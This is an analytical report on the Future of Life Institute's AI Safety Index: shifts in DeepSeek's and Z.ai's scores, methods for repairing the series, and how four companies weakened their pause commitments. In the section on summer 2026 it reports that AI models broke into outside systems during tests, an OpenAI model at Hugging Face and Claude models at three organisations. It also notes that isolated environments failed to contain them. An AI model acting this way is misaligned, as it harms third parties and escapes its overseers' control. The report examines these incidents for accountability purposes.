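Other explanations fit the same figures, because FLI also changed the indicators in those two domains. It dropped the Cisco and UK AISI/Gray Swan tests of resistance to attack, and in July the panel had singled out DeepSeek for high failure rates in adversarial testing. It also began recording support for its own statement on superintelligence, which reviewers noted Z.ai's leadership had endorsed.

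The companies had changed too. FLI credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. It credited DeepSeek with helping to set safety standards, and its employees with speaking more openly about extreme risks. China's binding labelling standard also dates from 2025, so some of the labelling may have been a new practice, though not a voluntary one.

Zeng's arrival alone can't explain why DeepSeek's Information Sharing score rose from 0 in July to 1.74 in December. The 0 means that every reviewer in July gave it an F. With three reviewers, the minimum in December, an A+ from Zeng and Fs from the other two would have averaged only 1.43 (4.3 ÷ 3). At least one other reviewer must have given DeepSeek more than an F, possibly Sharon Li, who joined at the same time as Zeng.

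The new legal material also had a partial precedent in the July 2025 edition. In its sheets for that edition, the Future of Life Institute noted, under the indicator for dangerous-capability tests, that public AI services in China must pass a security assessment supervised by the government. DeepSeek still scored 0 for Risk Assessment in that edition.

The clearest sign that the change in method affected scores is in Safety Frameworks, where the indicators stayed the same. Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored 0 in July because neither had published a framework. Neither had published one by December, but Z.ai's score rose to 0.88 and DeepSeek's to 0.55. Reviewers credited Z.ai for investing in its safety team and promising to share information with regulators, but FLI mentions nothing new from DeepSeek in this domain.

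DeepSeek's score for Risk Assessment also rose, from 0 to 1.00, although FLI assessed the same model, R1, both times and its comments again mention no new testing. DeepSeek may have published tests of R1 between the two assessments. If it did not, about 0.26 of its overall gain of 0.65 came from the two domains without any visible change by the company.

In July 2026, Z.ai fell to 0.88 and DeepSeek to 0.47. FLI had kept the legal material and Zeng was still on the panel, so the removal of either can't explain the drop. The two companies lost an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.08 for the five Western companies. Z.ai's score for Risk Assessment fell from 1.50 to an F (below 0.70), although FLI reports no weakening of the company's practices that would explain it. Z.ai may have tested its newest model less thoroughly, or the remaining reviewers may have decided that their earlier scores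 were too generous.

FLI's method almost certainly raised Z.ai's and DeepSeek's scores in December 2025. The legal material and the new reviewer explain only part of that rise, and neither explains the later fall. Neither change is a reliable guide to how the two companies treat safety. The case also limits what FLI can claim for its stable indicators, because DeepSeek's Safety Frameworks score moved by more than half a point even though the indicators stayed the same and the company still had no framework.

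### Repairing the series

FLI could remove some of this uncertainty with data it already has, because six people graded both of the last two editions. If FLI recalculated each company's scores using only their grades, readers could see how much of the change came from turnover among the graders. To keep individual grades private, FLI would have to leave out domains that only one or two of the six had graded both times.

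Publishing each reviewer's grades would reveal more. The Future of Life Institute wants reviewers to be candid, which is a sensible concern when they may want to work with the companies they grade. Giving each reviewer the same code number in every edition would offer some protection, though readers could guess some identities on such a small panel.

Readers could also use individual grades to estimate a margin of error, which FLI has never published. Suppose three reviewers grade each domain and typically differ as much as a B, a C+ and a C. Those grades have a standard deviation of 0.51, so the standard error of a domain score (the typical error due to which reviewers were chosen) is 0.51 ÷ √3, or 0.30. If disagreements in different domains are unrelated, the error in the overall score is 0.30 ÷ √6, or 0.12, and the error in a change between two separately chosen panels is 0.12 × √2, or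 0.17. By that measure, the leaders' falls in July 2026 would be noise, and xAI's fall would be about three times the typical error. The true error would be larger if a reviewer were strict in every domain, and smaller if the same reviewers graded both editions.

FLI could check whether the panel's expectations had risen by using anchor cases, which are descriptions of imaginary companies that reviewers grade in every edition. If reviewers who gave a case a C+ one year gave it a C the next, their standard would have risen by 0.3 grade points, and FLI could report that beside the real grades. Each description would have to stay the same, and reviewers might remember their earlier grade, though alternating several cases would help. New reviewers could grade the same cases to show how strict they are compared with the people they replaced.

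When a rater wants to change its indicators, it can publish an overlap edition, in which the same panel grades the same evidence with both the old and new indicators. The difference between the two sets of grades is the effect of the change. Statisticians use a similar method to connect old and new versions of a price index. FLI would need a separate adjustment for each company, since a new indicator on military use would affect a defence contractor's grade much more than that of a company with no military customers. The main drawback is the extra time reviewers would need, so an overlap edition covering only one or two domains would be easier.

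A rater that has changed its method can still score old evidence with the new criteria. This would help most with the jump between FLI's first two editions and with SaferAI's change of scale. It would be easier for FLI, which publishes its grading sheets in full, so its current panel could grade the July 2025 sheets. Those sheets would contain nothing on subjects FLI added later, and to fill those gaps researchers would have to search for old documents that companies may have changed or deleted. Reviewers would also know what happened afterward, and would find it hard, for example, to judge an old pause commitment without remembering that the company later dropped it.

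Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2020), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv, a major provider of ESG ratings, had made widespread changes to its past ratings. Companies with better ratings also had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but the researchers found no such relationship in the original data. Someone using only the rewritten scores could conclude that the ratings had been informative all along. An AI safety rater that rescores old evidence should therefore keep the original scores online, label the new ones and explain each difference.

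A fixed core of indicators is simpler to maintain. FLI already has one in practice, the 14 indicators in the three unchanged domains, and could report a separate score for them. The Transparency Index kept only nine of its 100 questions in its latest edition, too few for this purpose. A core also becomes less useful over time, because companies learn to satisfy it and it can't cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the rater chose the indicators. A rater would therefore need to publish the core score beside the full one.

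None of these methods separates a company's practice from its disclosure. FLI could partly do so because it highlights survey answers in its grading sheets. Reviewers could grade a domain first without those answers and then with them, and the difference would show how much a company had gained by giving FLI information it had not made public. To tell whether a company had changed its practice or only begun to describe it, FLI would also have to ask for dated copies of its policies that show when each took effect.

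## Checking the scores against company rules and conduct

Safety frameworks have dates and version numbers, so outsiders can check whether a company's rules became stricter or looser between two editions of a rating. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause commitments, though three of them improved other parts of their frameworks. Their conduct is harder to check, but in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious accidents soon after FLI gave them its two highest scores.

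### How the rules changed

The table compares earlier versions of each framework with the one in force on June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition. Most quotations below come from FLI's grading sheets, which quote the companies' documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.2 (May 2025) | First version (2023) | 1.0 (2024), 2.0 (2025) | 1.1 (July 2025) |
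| Version in force | 3.2 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2026) |
| Pause commitment | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Thresholds | Mixed | Unchanged | Stronger | Stronger |
| Outside review | Stronger | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Who can halt a release | Slightly stronger | Unchanged | Weaker | Slightly stronger |

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures. Since version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it has promised to delay only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" over its competitors, and Anthropic itself judges whether it still has that lead. This promise is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in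 version 3.4, effective July 8.

OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI deploy a more dangerous model if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

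Google DeepMind gradually weakened its commitment to halt deployment or development. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" doing so, and FLI finds no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1. METR, however, lists version 3.0 among the policies with conditions for halting both. The two organisations may be counting different things. Version 3.1 allows an external release only after a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not commit the company to stop work on the model.

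In its July 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", and at the next lower threshold it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". SaferAI had scored the old pause policy at 90 percent. Given the weight SaferAI assigns to that criterion, dropping the score to zero would lower Meta's total by only about 2.9 points out of 100.

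### Thresholds, outside review and authority

Anthropic's thresholds cover more dangers than before, but the consequences of crossing one are less certain. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy paired each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from a less ambitious set that Anthropic itself plans to adopt. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, adds thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, which the main policy leaves out.

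Anthropic now treats some of its plans as public goals instead of firm commitments. According to its change log, the company had met two of these goals by April 2, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It met both within six weeks of the new policy taking effect, so they may not have been very demanding. Outsiders can still check the list of goals and see when Anthropic changes it.

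Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One threshold covers a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances (stealth and situational awareness). Meta added loss of control as a risk and began using benchmark results to classify models' hacking abilities. Meta discloses no comparable threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is a serious gap.

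OpenAI's thresholds remain mostly descriptive. The company defines severe harm in numbers, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats. FLI found no clear link between such descriptions and particular test results.

Outside review has improved most at Anthropic. The company must now obtain an external review when a risk report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request other reviews and approve the reviewers. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. These are promises about future reviews, and one FLI reviewer still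 found "no independent audit" of Anthropic's safety testing.

OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at the "High" threshold and brings in outside evaluators "when warranted". It has no written duty to notify an outside body if a model exceeds its limits. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Meta's describes an audit function.

At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release. That decision needs approval from the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks, and FLI found it unclear whether they could veto other releases. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the internal Safety Advisory Group's advice, but a board committee can reverse leadership's decision. On paper, this gives OpenAI's board the clearest power of the four to stop a release.

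Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer about who approves response plans. Version 2.0 gave examples of the councils that would do so, while version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Meta's new framework says its Chief AI Officer approves deployment, but doesn't say whether the board can overrule that decision.

### Why the promises weakened

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so adopting strong safeguards on its own could be counterproductive. It says that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the danger might remain and Anthropic would have less influence over it. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to reinforce what had worked over more than two years, fix shortcomings, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

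An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the company had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic responding to the LessWrong copy said Anthropic employees had described the policy to him in those terms more than a dozen times and had told him to hold the company to it.

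A promise can influence people before anyone tests it. Employees may join a company, and governments may hold back from regulating it, because they believe it will stop at a certain point. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable. He still thought that openly breaking a commitment was better than breaking it silently later or quietly changing the policy just before a release.

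A conditional promise can also fail when companies most need it. Suppose two companies each promise to pause at a dangerous threshold unless the other is close behind. If both reach it in the same month, neither has to pause, even though each might have stopped if the other did. FLI's reviewers warned of this kind of race to the bottom, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

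Coordination could solve this problem. According to FLI, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these proposals depend on several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. They don't define what would trigger a pause or end it, or who would decide. Until someone settles those terms, the proposals are a poor substitute for the promises the companies have withdrawn.

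### Why Anthropic's grade rose

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which FLI's reviewers condemned the company's retreat on pausing. The grading rubric helps explain this, because its definitions of a C and a B do not mention a pause. A C describes a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, while a B describes a robust one that covers the main risks and has defined thresholds and oversight.

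Anthropic had added many measures that fit the description of a B grade. Its policy now requires a risk report every three to six months, covering possible paths to harm, test results, safeguards and the reasons for continuing. The company also had new rules on outside review, and the compliance framework set out tiers of risk.

A simplified example shows how these additions could outweigh a weaker pause commitment. Suppose that in December a reviewer thought each of the domain's four indicators deserved 2.65, Anthropic's actual score for the domain. In July the reviewer takes a full point off risk treatment because of the pause, and adds 0.7 each to risk identification and risk governance:

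(3.35 + 2.65 + 1.65 + 3.35) ÷ 4 = 2.75

The result is a B-, even though the reviewer lowered one indicator by a whole letter. FLI's reviewers grade the domain as a whole, so they may not have made this calculation. They may also have disagreed about how much the pause mattered. The real gain may have been small enough that the change in the panel could explain it.

The B- is a defensible grade for how thoroughly Anthropic describes how it manages risk, but it is a misleading guide to whether the company would stop building a dangerous model, because Anthropic has weakened its promise to do so. FLI could grade the two separately by bringing back the indicator for conditional pauses that it used in 2024.

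### The accidents of summer 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), these tests dated back to April.

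FLI had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face breach but after some of the Anthropic tests. FLI's reviewers may have graded Anthropic without knowing about failures that had already happened but that the company had not yet disclosed.

Anyone who expected the top-ranked companies to have the fewest known accidents would have been wrong. But the accidents are weak evidence that these companies were less careful than the others. A company has to notice an accident and disclose it before outsiders can count it:

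disclosed accidents = actual accidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose a careful company has 10 accidents, notices 90 percent of them and discloses 90 percent of those, so outsiders learn of about eight. A careless company has 20 accidents, notices 30 percent and discloses 30 percent of those, so outsiders learn of about two. The careful company appears about four times as dangerous, although it had half as many accidents.

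Differences in testing and capability make the comparison even harder. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test, but it may release a dangerous model without knowing it. The same mistake is also more dangerous with a more capable model. The absence of a similar disclosure from xAI or DeepSeek is therefore not good evidence that their practices were safer.

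FLI's grades in another domain, Existential Safety, were more informative about the weakness behind these accidents. That domain includes an indicator on how companies monitor and control their models during internal use, and OpenAI and Anthropic each received a D+ in the domain overall. FLI also warned that companies were not examining the risks of internal use closely enough.

FLI didn't predict that a model would attack another company during a test, and it gave the other seven companies even lower grades in the same domain. FLI identified a weakness across the industry in its comments, but its ranking did not show at which company that weakness would first cause known harm. Disclosures from two companies are too few to establish how well the ratings predict accidents in general.

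A better test would require every company to look for the same kinds of accident and report them under the same rules. Researchers would also need to know how many tests each company had run and how capable its models were. Mandatory incident reporting could help, and Anthropic's compliance framework already describes how the company will meet reporting duties in California and the EU. Until such data exist, a rater that simply lowers grades after disclosures could encourage companies to withhold incidents. FLI has separate indicators for incidents and for reporting them, so it can criticise a company for an incident and still credit it for the disclosure.

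### What caused the improvements

FLI's main evidence that its index influences companies is their growing participation in its survey. Two of six companies answered in 2024, and five of nine did in 2026. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation "shows that they care". Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, though, and answering a survey takes a company little effort and earns it credit in the index. Participation is good evidence that companies care about their grades, but much weaker evidence that they have changed how they build models.

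FLI's recommendations and criticisms in 2025 provide a better test, because it is possible to check what companies did afterward:

| What FLI asked for or criticised in 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta should answer the survey | It did |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should publish whistleblowing policies | Only Anthropic had done so |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state safety laws | Reviewers still found both companies hostile to regulation at times |
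| Companies lacked human uplift trials | None had run one on its flagship model |
| Companies lacked independent review of their safety tests | Almost none had it |

Companies mostly adopted the suggestions that were easy to carry out and did not address the harder problems. Even Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may have had a cause besides the ratings. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers from retaliation, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for those who use it. Anthropic had already promised to publish its policy when the law passed, so the law can't be the whole explanation, but it gave the company another reason to follow through.

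The spread of safety frameworks is also hard to credit to FLI. Seven of the twelve companies that METR counted as having a framework in December 2025 have never appeared in FLI's index, and Z.ai, which has appeared in every edition, still has no framework. The Seoul commitments, which required a framework by a set date, are a more likely cause of much of the spread, though public pressure from raters may have helped.

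The influence of binding rules is easier to see in the text of the newest frameworks. Several passages closely follow the California law or the EU's code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act:

| Law or code | Company framework |
|---|---|
| California defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Anthropic's compliance framework uses more than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
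| California protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" | Meta uses the same phrase for what employees can report |
| The EU code calls for adequate human, financial and computational resources for risk management | Meta promises its risk director the same three kinds of resources |
| The EU code calls for defined responsibilities at all levels of the organisation | Google DeepMind says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" |

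Frameworks published before California passed its law in September 2025 used different figures. OpenAI's, from April 2025, refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and xAI's, from August, to more than a hundred deaths. The match between Anthropic's figures and the law's is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Anthropic calls its document a compliance framework.

These similarities are good evidence that laws changed what companies wrote, but weaker evidence that they changed what companies did, since a company can copy a legal phrase to describe an existing practice. However, California also requires companies to follow their published frameworks and to explain material changes within 30 days, so they have a stronger reason to keep these promises than when the only penalty was a lower grade.

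The same laws may encourage companies to promise less, since California doesn't require a pause at any particular level of danger but can fine a company for breaking its own promise to pause. This might help explain Anthropic's change in 2026, though Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason. It can't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind softened their wording before California's law passed.

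The EU code goes further by requiring companies to base decisions about developing or releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable. But companies have considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable, so the code doesn't fully replace a clear promise to stop.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 may soon provide a more direct test of whether ratings or laws change companies' practices. It requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. FLI has criticised the lack of independent review for years, yet Google DeepMind and Meta still describe no audit function in their frameworks. If they introduce one only when the Illinois requirement applies to them, the law will be a much more convincing explanation than the ratings.

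Accidents have also changed company practice, apparently faster than ratings or laws have. By August 2026 OpenAI had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind, and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its new monitoring reportedly added about 20 percent to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), much more than it costs to answer a survey or publish a policy.

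OpenAI said these measures were only partly a response to the breach, and that it was tightening its standards as its models became more capable. It had also found that Astra, a different model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI may therefore have made the pauses partly because its existing framework still called for a halt at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. The breach had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.
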